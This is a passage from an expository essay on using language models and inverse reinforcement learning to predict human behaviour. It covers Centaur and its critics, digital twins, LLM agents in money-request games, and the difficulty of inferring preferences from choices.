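The fine-tuning data did not include these tasks, but Llama's earlier training data must have included a great deal about logic puzzles and psychology experiments. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) described the two-choice task to other language models without training them on it. Those models fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. So for this task at least, fine-tuning on ten million recorded choices may not have been necessary.

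### Running on its own choices

All the scores above come from predicting one choice at a time, given the person's real earlier choices. Someone simulating an experiment before running it doesn't have those choices, so Centaur has to continue from its own. Its errors can then compound, as they can in a program that learns to drive by copying a human.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain the difference with a simple model. Suppose a person chooses between two options 100 times. The first gives a reward 80% of the time and the second 20%, but after 50 trials the chances swap without warning. The person picks the first option 55 times, notices that it now rarely gives a reward, and picks the second from then on. A *repetition model*, which ignores rewards and repeats the person's last choice with a probability of 99%, correctly predicts 98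 of the 99 choices after the first. It misses only the switch, because it is given the person's actual previous choice before each prediction.

Without the record, the same model picks its first option at random and then switches about once in a hundred trials, whether or not it is winning. On average, the person gets about 77 payoffs and the model gets 50. A model can therefore predict the next choice well and still miss what the experiment was designed to measure.

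Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on this task. It predicted choices better than Llama without fine-tuning did, although the choices came from an artificial learner, not from people. When Centaur ran on its own choices, it adapted only weakly after the swap. In some runs it kept choosing the same option to the end, and in others it switched back and forth between the two. Llama adapted more like the artificial learner. Centaur may have adapted less because training to predict the next choice rewards a model for copying the person's last few choices, much as the driving program came to rely on its brake light.

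The second test used the *horizon task*, which is in Psych-101. The experimenter dictates participants' first four choices, and participants then make either one or six free choices. People with six choices left try the less promising option more often, since they can still use what they learn. Centaur predicted human choices about as well as a specialised model, but its own choices didn't show this pattern.

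Binz and colleagues had given the opposite impression. In their simulations of the same task, Centaur earned about as many points as people did (54.1 on average, compared with 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar extent. The two teams measured different things, and a model can earn as many points as people without exploring more when it has more choices left. Still, a researcher who used Centaur to study the effect of the horizon would have got the wrong answer.

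Binz and colleagues ran two other simulations, and Centaur's behaviour resembled people's in both. In the two-choice task, people differ in how far they plan ahead, and Centaur's runs showed a similar mix of strategies. In the other, the participant watches players in simple economic games and predicts their moves. People predict human players better than artificial ones, whose moves are generated by a formula. So did Centaur, which was right 64% of the time about human players and 35% about artificial ones. Marcel Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur must therefore have picked up something important about human cognition.

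The third test by Namazova and colleagues, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Psych-101. Participants match cards by colour, shape or number, and must work out from feedback alone which rule applies. The rule occasionally changes without notice. People sometimes stick with the old rule after it has failed, or abandon the correct one while it is still working. Centaur made far more errors of both kinds than people did. A specialised model with four parameters predicted people's next choices better than Centaur did and behaved more like people.

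This comparison was harder for Centaur than the one on Maggie's farm, because the specialised model had learned from 80% of the 375 students who took the card test, whereas Centaur had no data from it. On Maggie's farm, by contrast, the specialised model's parameters came from another experiment. Together the two results suggest that a specialised model is a good choice for someone who already has data on the task, but a risky one for someone who doesn't. They don't show that Centaur can replace the missing data, since it behaved unlike people on the card test and nobody knew beforehand that it would.

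### Superhuman memory

Most people can repeat a list of about seven digits. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256, and that they could prompt it to give reaction times of 1 millisecond. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, they call its behaviour "wildly implausible" when they make simple changes to an experiment or give it absurd instructions.

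The memory result arises because the digits stay in the text the model works from, so it only has to copy them. *CogBattery* (2026) found something similar in other language models, which repeated lists of nine digits correctly 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people. But they reversed lists of three digits correctly only 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people. *CogBattery* notes that such figures don't measure memory capacity, because the list remains visible. This still matters for forecasting, because nothing in Centaur's design limits its memory the way human memory is limited, so it can imitate human forgetting only where its training data show it.

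The evidence on reaction times is more mixed. People tend to take longer over choices that are hard to predict, so Binz and colleagues measured how evenly Centaur spread its probabilities over the available options and used this to estimate nearly four million real response times. Their statistical model accounted for 87% of the variation using Centaur's probabilities, compared with 75% using Llama's and 77% using those of the specialised models. Centaur's uncertainty therefore helps predict how long people take, even though Centaur will also produce a reaction time that no human could achieve.

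Bowers and colleagues also object that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026), in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality*, argue that Centaur has only ever done one task. In all 160 experiments, they say, it reads a story about someone taking part and guesses how the story continues, rather than taking part itself.

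These are serious objections to calling Centaur a theory of the mind, but they matter less for prediction, as with the tide tables. But if Centaur continues stories, as Orr and colleagues describe, it can only predict behaviour that can be written as a story without losing the details needed for the prediction.

An opaque predictor can also help researchers find a theory. In one experiment, participants chose between two products that four experts, some more reliable than others, had each rated as good or bad. Binz and colleagues asked a language model called DeepSeek-R1 to explain the choices. It suggested that people pick the product with more good ratings and follow the most reliable expert in a tie. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule predicted badly. In all of these, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings but a more reliable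 expert behind it. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average:

value = σ × (ratings weighted by reliability) + (1 − σ) × (number of good ratings)

where σ lies between 0 and 1. On a measure that rewards good fit and penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the first rule scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the new rule 71.7. Binz and colleagues developed and scored the new rule on the same participants, which probably flatters it. Even so, once someone had found the right formula, a single line did as well as a model with 70 billion parameters.

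### Does Centaur use the instructions?

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur relies on patterns in people's key presses and pays little attention to the task. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and changed the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial.
- They removed everything except the person's choices.
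- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text contained.

When the instructions were missing or misleading, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, and better than Llama on two. When only the choices were left, it beat the specialised models on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions. They also report that it did best with the original text in every case, so it made some use of the text other than the choices.

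The instruction to answer J is a weaker test than it seems, because Centaur's job is to predict a particular person and the text goes on to show that person pressing other keys. A sensible observer would soon conclude that the person was ignoring the instruction. Centaur's predictions of the first few choices would be more informative, because the text has not yet contradicted the instruction. The other two changes don't have this problem. They show that on some tasks a person's past choices are enough for Centaur to score well, as *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* also argues.

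Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's creators did not respond to questions about Liu and Ding's results before publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that four tasks don't refute the approach but do "shift the burden of proof".

The most detailed answer has come from other researchers. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and then removed information from the texts of 27 experiments, using eight of the models. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

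R = (guessing score − score with changed text) / (guessing score − score with full text)

Suppose a task has two options, so guessing scores 0.69, and Centaur scores 0.44 with the full text. If removing the instructions raises the score to 0.48, R is 0.84, the average that Oh and Gobet found. They then kept the layout of each trial but hid its content, replacing "a big black square" with "a shape" and the number of points with "some points". R fell to −0.12, which is worse than guessing, and to −0.26 when only the choices were left.

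So past choices alone are not enough on most tasks. Liu and Ding's result for the instructions seems to hold more widely than their result for the choices, perhaps because the trials themselves usually reveal what the task is. One difficulty with the new result is that missing information alone should reduce a model's performance to the level of guessing, not below it. The masked texts look unlike anything in Psych-101, so they may also have misled the models. Training a model on masked texts would separate the two effects.

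Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. In a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects, the trials are independent, and shuffling hardly changed the predictions. In a task where people choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, each offer depends on the previous answer, and shuffling changed the predictions. One would expect this of a model that had learned how the two tasks work.

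### What more data and bigger models add

Within the experiments that Psych-101 covers, model size mattered very little. Oh and Gobet found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could predict new participants as well as their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur, provided that its fine-tuned corrections were large enough. More data of the same kind didn't help much either. Each doubling of the number of participants improved their largest model's score by less than the previous doubling, with the gain falling from 0.016 to 0.008.

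Eight comparable models scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on the Psych-101 experiments, but between 0.788 and 1.033 on 18 experiments outside it, where the largest models in each family did best. All 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning on the familiar experiments, but only three beat it on the new ones. For an unfamiliar experiment, a larger model not trained on Psych-101 was therefore usually a better choice than a smaller one that was.

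As with the random forest and the gambles, testing only on new participants would not have revealed this. Training on the 160 experiments made the model very good at predicting how new people behave in those experiments, and somewhat better at predicting behaviour in similar ones. Much of its ability to predict behaviour in less similar experiments seems to come from the underlying language model.

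It remains unknown how much a wider range of experiments would help. When Oh and Gobet reduced the data, they kept some participants from all 160 experiments, so they measured the value of more people, not of more kinds of task. The most direct test of breadth would be to train the same model on, say, 40, 80 and 160 experiments and compare the results on new ones, but nobody appears to have done this. A successor dataset, Psych-201, is about 3.5 times as large as the one used to train Centaur.

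### From people in general to one person

As far as the data show, each participant in Psych-101 took part in only one experiment. Centaur can use someone's earlier choices in a task to predict later ones, but it could not learn from Psych-101 how a person who takes risks with money behaves when sharing it. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, collected data on how the same people behave in different tasks. About 600 people each did up to six of twelve tasks. The tasks fell into four groups: bandit tasks, trade-offs such as risky or delayed payments, learning the structure of a set of objects, and social decisions such as how to divide money.

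Asano and colleagues' model, Cross-Centaur, receives descriptions of two tasks and a person's record in the first. It then predicts that person's choices in the second, one at a time. To check whether the person's own record mattered, they replaced it with somebody else's or left it out. The table gives the negative log-likelihood for people who were not in the training data.

| Second task | Own record | Someone else's record | No record |
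|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| Trade-off | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.889 |
| Structure | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.804 |
| Social | 1.065 | 1.119 | 1.125 |

A person's own record helped in all four groups, most of all with trade-offs and social decisions, where one would expect stable differences in character. For trade-offs, it raised the typical probability the model gave to the person's actual choice from about 41% to 45%. But a stranger's record gave about a third of this improvement, and for structure tasks it helped almost as much as the person's own. The gains might look larger if the model had to predict a whole session in advance, because the text already includes the person's earlier choices in the second task, which leaves less for the first task to add.

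Asano and colleagues also withheld each task from training altogether. Cross-Centaur then beat a version of Centaur based on the same 8-billion-parameter language model on nine of the twelve tasks, but on seven of these the difference was less than 0.01. Cross-Centaur had learned something about how people's behaviour is related across these particular tasks, but much less that applied to a new one.

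Other researchers start from what people say about themselves. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer as that person would. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, the model's answer matched the person's about 69% of the time. When people answered again two weeks later, they repeated their earlier answers about 81% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, which the paper calls normalised accuracy. Models given only a person's age, sex, race and politics reached 0.71, so the interviews added a good deal to an already high baseline. In economic games, where people's choices affected payments, the corresponding figure for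 the interview-based models was 0.66.

People's consistency with their own earlier answers is a useful standard for a model, but a model can exceed it. Suppose someone answers yes to a question on 80% of days and no on the rest. Their answers on two different days agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy would be 1.18 (0.8 / 0.68). A score of 0.85 therefore leaves room to improve by more than 0.15.

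*Twin-2K-500* (2025), by Olivier Toubia and colleagues, provides data for similar models, called *digital twins*. More than 2,000 people answered over 500 questions about their personality, attitudes, abilities and economic preferences, and later answered some of them again. Twins given a person's answers to the other questions predicted these second answers correctly about 72% of the time, compared with about 82% for the person's own first answers.

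A twin with high accuracy may still capture little about individuals. If 90% of commuters would take the bus in snow, a twin that always answers "bus" is right 90% of the time but doesn't distinguish between commuters. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (2025), by some of the same researchers, tested for this by comparing people with their twins in 19 new studies, some of which used entirely new material. The twins were right about 75% of the time, but so were models given only basic facts such as age and sex. The correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they imitated, which depends on distinguishing between people, averaged only about 0.2. It was higher when the twins were given people's answers to the 500 questions, so those answers helped to distinguish one person from another, though not by much.

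## Predicting play in games nobody has played

Centaur and the digital twins learned from records of what people had done or said. Researchers can also write a theory of human behaviour into a language model's instructions (its *prompt*) and have the model apply the theory to a situation with no records. Games played for small sums of money are a convenient way to test this, because researchers can invent a new game, predict how people will play it, and then pay people to play.

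### The 11–20 game

In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) describe a two-player game. Each player asks for a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. If Anna asks for 19 and Ben asks for 20, she gets 39 and he gets 20.

The best request depends on what the other player will do. In *level-k* theory, people differ in how many steps ahead they think. A level-0 player ignores the opponent and asks for 20. A level-1 player expects that and asks for 19, a level-2 player expects 19 and asks for 18, and so on.

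Standard game theory instead predicts a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Here, players must choose at random, with probabilities that give every request they use the same average payoff. Asking for 20 always pays 20. Asking for 19 pays 19 + 20p on average, where p is the probability that the opponent asks for 20, so p must be 5%. By the same reasoning, players must ask for 19 with probability 10%, 18 with 15%, 17 with 20%, and 16 and 15 with 25% each.

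Of the 108 students, 73% asked for 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45% in the equilibrium. Arad and Rubinstein had other students play a version in which a player could also win the bonus by asking for 20 when the opponent asked for 11. This leaves the equilibrium unchanged, since nobody in it asks for 11. Yet 47% of these students asked for 19, compared with 12% in the original game. Data from one game can therefore predict play poorly after a small change in the rules, even where standard theory predicts no change.

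### Two prompts that fit the same offers

*General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) uses an invented example to explain the problem of choosing a prompt. In a *dictator game*, one person divides a sum of money with a stranger, who has to accept. Suppose the sum is $20 and eight people give away $6, $6, $7, $7, $8, $8, $9 and $9. One prompt tells a language model to pick random numbers between 6 and 9. Another tells it that it is "self-interested but fair". Both might reproduce the eight gifts. But if the sum is only $5, the first prompt leads to gifts larger than the sum, while a self-interested but fair person might give $1 or $2.

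The usual test of a model, fitting it to part of the data and predicting the rest, can't tell the two prompts apart here. The held-back offers will also lie between $6 and $9, so both prompts will pass. The first prompt has overfitted to the $20 game rather than to particular people in it. Researchers need offers from a game with a different sum to distinguish the prompts, just as they need a snowy morning to distinguish the commuter's two rules.

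Even with offers from a $5 game, many prompts would still fit the data. "Give slightly less than half" fits both games, but it gives no clear instruction for a game in which three people pay into a shared fund. Manning and Horton found that they could not start with a huge pool of prompts and rely on data to remove the bad ones, because too many prompts produce the same behaviour in any one game. They therefore consider only prompts based on a theory that researchers already have reason to believe, so the theory defines what learning theory calls the hypothesis class.

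### Fitting a mixture of reasoners

For the 11–20 game, their method had four steps:

1. They wrote ten prompts, most of them based on level-k theory. One tells the model that it varies "between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker", and another that it is Homo economicus, the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks.
2. They had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, play the game 100 times with each prompt.
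3. They gave each prompt a weight, choosing the weights so that the mixture matched the 108 students as closely as possible.
4. They kept these weights and tested the mixture on two other versions of the game that Arad and Rubinstein had studied.

If P₁(x) is the share of requests for x shekels under the first prompt, the mixture predicts

share of requests for x = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + … + w₁₀P₁₀(x)

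where the weights cannot be negative and add up to 1. The prompt for levels 1 to 3 received a weight of 47%, and one for levels 0 to 5 received 34%. Homo economicus received none.

Manning and Horton measured how far each prediction's negative log-likelihood exceeded that of the students' actual frequencies, so a perfect match scores 0. Without any of these prompts, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87% of cases and scored 2.7, while the mixture scored 0.3. In the version with the extra bonus, the mixture scored 0.28 and the plain model 0.95. In a version where asking for less costs players less, they scored 0.15 and 0.93.

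The researchers repeated the procedure with prompts unrelated to strategic reasoning. Ten prompts that each tell the model always to pick one particular number could match the students exactly on the original game, but did worse than the plain model on the other two versions. A set of twenty historical figures didn't fit even the original game well, although the procedure gave almost 90% of the weight to Julius Caesar.

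These tests are weaker than they look because Arad and Rubinstein published the results for all three versions in 2012 and explained them by a mix of reasoning levels. Manning and Horton knew this when they wrote the prompts, and GPT-4o may have been trained on it. Manning and Horton therefore made up four new games with numbers from 1 to 10 or 1 to 7 and had 955 people play them online. The mismatch with these people's choices was 53% to 73% smaller for the mixture than for the plain model. In two of the games, the mixture predicted people's choices better than the students' choices in the corresponding original game did.

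The gain was smaller in a separate experiment on sharing money. The prompts gave the model ratings from 1 to 10 for self-interest, concern for fairness and concern for the total payoff, and the researchers fitted these ratings to six dictator games. In eight new three-player games, the prompted model's prediction of the share of people choosing a given option was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the plain model. The error was also 26 points with prompts about swimming ability, taxidermy and a television comedy.

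### A random sample from 883,320 games

For their largest test, Manning and Horton defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the numbers players could choose, the points for each number, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. In one game, players choose a number between 5 and 14 and receive that many points minus two, and both get 10 more if their numbers differ by exactly 6. Some games reward cooperation, and others have at most one winner.

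The researchers drew 1,500 games at random and recruited 4,500 people to play one game each. After exclusions, they had choices from 4,249 people in 1,490 games, about three per game. They also had 100 copies of GPT-4o play each game, using the ten prompts with the weights from the 108 students.

Level-k predictions would have been difficult to calculate directly, because in many of these games the highest number is not the obvious choice, and the theory has no general rule for what an unthinking player would do instead. A language model can fill this gap with its general knowledge. Nash equilibrium is difficult to apply for a different reason: a game can have several equilibria. One game in the sample had 10,051 symmetric equilibria, so the researchers needed a further rule to choose between them. They also compared the agents with a *cognitive hierarchy* model, in which level-0 players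 choose at random and each higher level responds to a mix of all the lower ones. They set the average level at 1.5, a figure from earlier studies.

| Benchmark | Probability the agents gave to people's choices, relative to the benchmark | How often the benchmark's top choice was right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4o | 1.54 times | 16.8% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1.48 times | 28.5% |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 times | 30.4% |
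| Uniform guessing | 1.22 times | – |

A ratio of 1.54 means that the agents typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of 20% where the plain model gave it 13%. The last row shows that guessing uniformly among the permitted numbers did better than plain GPT-4o, Nash equilibrium or the cognitive hierarchy model, so these were weak baselines.

The measure also penalizes confident mistakes, and the penalty is infinite when a model gives zero probability to a choice that someone makes, as an equilibrium often does. To avoid this, the researchers assumed that players choose at random 20% of the time, except in the cognitive hierarchy model, which already includes random play. The agents' lead over Nash equilibrium grows to a ratio of about 2.5 if this share is 5%, and shrinks to about 1.2 if it is 30%. The agents predicted the spread of people's choices better than the equilibrium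 did, but their top choice was right less often, for 24.3% of people.

### What the random sample guarantees

Because the researchers drew the games at random, the average lead in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the average lead across the whole family. For the comparison with plain GPT-4o, their standard error implies a 95% interval for the ratio of about 1.48 to 1.59. The uncertainty comes from two sources:

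squared standard error ≈ (variation between games + noise within a game / m) / n

Here n is the number of games and m is the number of people per game. With a fixed number of participants, testing many games with a few people each is therefore better than testing a few games with many people each.

Andrews and colleagues give the same kind of guarantee for new groups of people in their comparison of gambles. The games don't have to resemble each other, since large differences between them only widen the interval. The guarantee also holds if GPT-4o has read about some of the games, because such games are as common in the sample as in the family, apart from chance differences.

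The guarantee applies to an average, so we can infer little from it about any one game. The agents failed to beat Nash equilibrium in about 38% of the sampled games, although with three people per game some of this is noise. The guarantee also covers only games in the family, because no others could have been sampled. This excludes any game with a number above 40, a third player or a second round. Researchers could define a larger family, but they would have to be able to draw games from it and have people play them, and this would not work for future government policies, which nobody can sample at random.

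### Profiles of earlier players

Manning and Horton relied on a theory of how people reason in such games. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, used data from earlier games to decide what a prompt should say about people. They studied three kinds of game:

- In *public-goods games*, members of a group repeatedly decide how much money to keep and how much to put into a shared fund that benefits everyone.
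- In *bargaining games*, three players trade chips that are worth different amounts to each of them, and players know only their own values.
- The *money-request games* are the ones from Manning and Horton's sample.

For each kind of game, the researchers built profiles from one set of players and tested them on other people under new rules. In bargaining, for instance, the earlier games had two or three types of chip and the new ones had four.

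A language model read the record of an earlier player and rated behavioural features from 0 to 10, citing evidence for each rating. Another language model then played using this profile. To choose the features, the researchers first tried each one alone in simulations of the earlier games and kept the best. In public-goods games, this was how sharply players cut their contributions after others had behaved badly. In bargaining games, it was how many chips they tried to trade at once, and in money-request games, how closely they followed the payoffs. The researchers then added features for as long as the simulations improved, and ended up with two for each type of game.

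They scored the results by

100 × (D_guess − D) / (D_guess − D_human)

D is the average distance the simulated outcomes would have to shift to match the distribution of human outcomes. D_guess is the same measure for an uninformed guess, and D_human is the expected distance between two samples of people. For the best feature in public-goods games, D was 0.149, D_guess was 0.258 and D_human was 0.091, so the simulation closed about 65% of the gap between D_guess and D_human.

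| Game | No profile | Best general description | One feature | Two features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | −1.0 | 18.6 | 65.5 | 59.0 | 62.5 |
| Bargaining | 40.5 | 50.8 | 77.5 | 69.5 | 53.1 |
| Money requests | 12.2 | 37.1 | 73.5 | 68.0 | 70.8 |

The general descriptions came from three existing collections, including the Twin-2K-500 surveys, and described people who had not played these games. Each scored lower than a single well-chosen feature.

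Longer profiles brought no clear gain under new rules, and in bargaining the full profile did clearly worse than one feature. But when the researchers divided the bargaining data so that the earlier and later games had the same mix of rules, the full profile scored 81.0, compared with 67.8 for the best single feature. This test had only 18 games, but it resembles the census example in the first section, where extra data columns did no harm until the model moved from California to Texas.

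A profile's value also depends on how well the model does without one. The scores in the table come from GPT-5-mini. When the larger GPT-5.1 played the bargaining games, it scored 91.6 without a profile, and adding one made no clear difference. But in public-goods games, a profile raised its score from −9.3 to 58.6.

Na and colleagues also used profiles from one kind of game to simulate play in another. Profiles from public-goods and bargaining games improved the simulation of money requests, though less than that game's own profiles did. But the one-feature profile from money requests lowered the public-goods score from −1.0 to −68.0. The researchers suggest that a single request reveals less about people than many rounds of play. The feature may also mean something different in each game. Describing someone as following the payoffs means they understood the rules in a money-request game,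 but in a public-goods game it may suggest that they contribute nothing.

### Could the models have read the answers?

Asking a language model to predict experimental results it has already read does not test its ability to predict behaviour. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) used the 11–20 game partly because models are less likely to have memorised it than more famous games. According to Manning and Horton, the models in that study asked mostly for 19, even after fine-tuning or when prompts gave them traits such as age and sex. Models reciting the published results would have asked for 17 and 18 more often.

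Na and colleagues used models whose knowledge ended in 2024, and their three datasets became public in 2025. The models' training data could still have included decades of earlier research on similar games. Using that research to make forecasts is legitimate, but the forecasts may be worse for situations that nobody has written about.

### Accuracy on average and in each game

The scores for money requests combine the results of all games with the same bonus rule, which can hide large errors. Suppose everyone asks for the lowest number in one game and the highest in another. A simulation that swaps the two would match the combined requests perfectly while getting every request wrong.

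Na and colleagues therefore also compared the requests game by game. On average, simulated requests differed from people's requests by 27% of the permitted range without a profile and by 32% with the best feature. So the profile improved the overall distribution of requests but made predictions for individual games worse.

The test may partly explain this, because it used only one simulated request per game. With only one request, a simulation that always gives the most common answer can score better than one that reproduces the human mix, as with the survey answers in the previous section. Manning and Horton avoided this problem by simulating 100 choices in every game and comparing the probabilities with people's choices in that game. Their results are therefore better evidence that a prompt can help with individual games, although the lead over uniform guessing was small.

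### Do such agents escape the Lucas critique?

Manning and Horton write that the Lucas critique applies less, if at all, to their agents, because a language model can read about a new policy and work out how to respond. Horton had already made this argument in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023). It has some force, because the old econometric models assumed that the baker would go on responding to prices as before, whereas an agent can take into account that all prices are now rising. The agents also adapted to many bonus rules missing from the data used to fit them.

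But parts of the agents are fixed too, including the weights on the ten prompts, which come from 108 students who each played one game once. People who play repeatedly learn what others do, and their depth of reasoning may change, as the baker's expectations did. Manning and Horton tested only first-time play, but people live with a tax or a benefit for years.

An agent that adapts may adapt differently from people. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that language-model agents are less loss-averse than people and value future rewards less. Such an agent could easily misjudge how firms would respond to a temporary tax credit, because their response depends on how they weigh investing now against investing later.

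Evaluating a policy in advance requires knowing how people will respond to that particular change in the rules. Na and colleagues state that their improvement in combined accuracy does not establish this. Manning and Horton's games are also an easy case by Lucas's standard of an announced and well-understood policy, because the players read the rules and answered a question about them before choosing.

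## Inferring what people want from what they do

In Manning and Horton's games, the rules stated what players could earn, so a forecaster only had to work out how people would reason. Elsewhere, people's aims are usually unknown. Economists and computer scientists try to infer them from past behaviour, then predict how people would pursue the same aims in a new situation.

Suppose the commuter cycles over the same bridge every morning until the city closes it. A rule that copies her habits can't predict which detour she will take, but an analyst who has worked out that she dislikes hills more than distance can predict her new route from a map. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Google researchers used 110 million trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these preferences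 improved a global measure of route quality by 16–24%.

Knowing people's aims can also help predict how they would respond to policies nobody has tried. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied little, so past purchases don't show how Danes would respond to a lower one. Economists used choices made under the high tax to infer what Danes want from a car, then calculated what would happen under other taxes. They concluded that a lower car tax and a higher petrol tax would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon emissions. Lucas had recommended this kind of model for predicting the effects of untried policies.

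Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its modern form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants its immediate result. A *policy* is a complete rule for what the person does in every situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

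r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The *discount factor* β, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward.

A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes no action better than any other. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell therefore preferred, among the rewards that fit, those under which the observed behaviour is clearly better than the alternatives. Most later methods instead assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning they choose an action with probability proportional to e^(Q/σ), where Q is the action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and σ sets how random the choices are. A reward of zero then predicts that all actions are equally likely, so a commuter who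 cycles on 70% of dry mornings is evidence against it. Researchers used a method of this kind on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted almost 80% of the routes they had held back.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Noisy rationality still leaves many rewards that fit equally well. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example, which with σ = 1 is

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in situation s. Under this reward, the commuter simply wants to do whatever she usually does. It fits her behaviour perfectly, but it predicts the same choices however much their consequences change, so she would go on riding up to the closed bridge. An analyst who infers this reward has learned only her habits.

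*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the ambiguity arises because such choices depend only on differences in value between actions. Adding a bonus for entering a situation and subtracting an equivalent amount on leaving it therefore changes no choices, which is called *potential shaping*. For example, with a discount factor of β = 0.9, a bonus of 90 today cancels out a charge of 100 tomorrow. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, if the consequences of actions stay fixed, the only other ambiguity is in situations that the person's behaviour never reaches, where the reward can be anything. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that a better method cannot remove the ambiguity, because the data would look the same under each of these rewards.

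The ambiguity does no harm as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that all the rewards that fit a noisily rational person rank every possible policy in the same order. In a new environment, they may recommend opposite actions. In a version of Skalse and Abate's example, a woman walks on ice. When she steps east, she ends up directly east, north-east or south-east with equal probability, and steps in other directions slip in the same way. Here are two rewards she might have:

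- Any eastward movement is worth 1 and any westward movement is worth −1.
- Moving directly east is worth −1 and moving diagonally east is worth 2. The signs are reversed for west.

A step east is worth 1 on average under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. A step west is worth −1 under both, and steps north and south are worth 0. Her behaviour on the ice therefore can't show which reward she has. When the ice melts and every step goes straight, she will walk east under the first reward and west under the second.

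Watching the same person in more than one environment helps to identify what they want. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that two environments are enough to determine a noisily rational person's reward, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. Economists more often assume that they know the reward for one option. A 2026 study of serialised fiction, for example, set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. If such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit past choices perfectly but predict new ones badly. Some predictions are safer because they are the same under every reward that fits the past choices.

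### Planners and rewards

So far, the analyst has known how people turn their aims into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an analyst who lacks this knowledge. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, which takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes.

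Suppose Leo keeps losing at chess. Whenever his opponent offers a pawn as bait, Leo takes it with his queen and loses the queen on the next move. At least four pairs of a reward (what Leo wants) and a planner (how he chooses moves given what he wants) fit all his games. These pairs lead to different predictions about what he will do if a coach points out the trap, and to different conclusions about what would help him.

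| What Leo wants | How he chooses | After the coach's hint | What would help him |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win | Looks only one move ahead | Leaves the pawn | Lessons or more time |
| To lose | Sees the trap and picks the best move for his aim | Takes the pawn | A stronger opponent |
| To win | Sees the trap and picks the worst move for his aim | Takes the pawn | Someone else choosing his moves |
| Nothing | Takes pawns whatever he wants | Takes the pawn | Nothing |

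If Leo leaves the pawn alone after the hint, only the first pair in the table still fits what he did. But a pair that is not in the table fits just as well, in which Leo wants to lose, looks one move ahead, and picks the move that looks *worst* for losing. He will take the pawn before the hint and leave it afterwards, exactly as if he wanted to win.

Reversing both the reward and the planner always leaves a person's policy unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows this policy completely, including what the person would do after any hint. Even then, any reward fits the policy when combined with a suitable planner.

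### Why simplicity does not help

A preference for short programs favoured addition over quus, so one might hope that it would also favour the reasonable account of Leo. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't:

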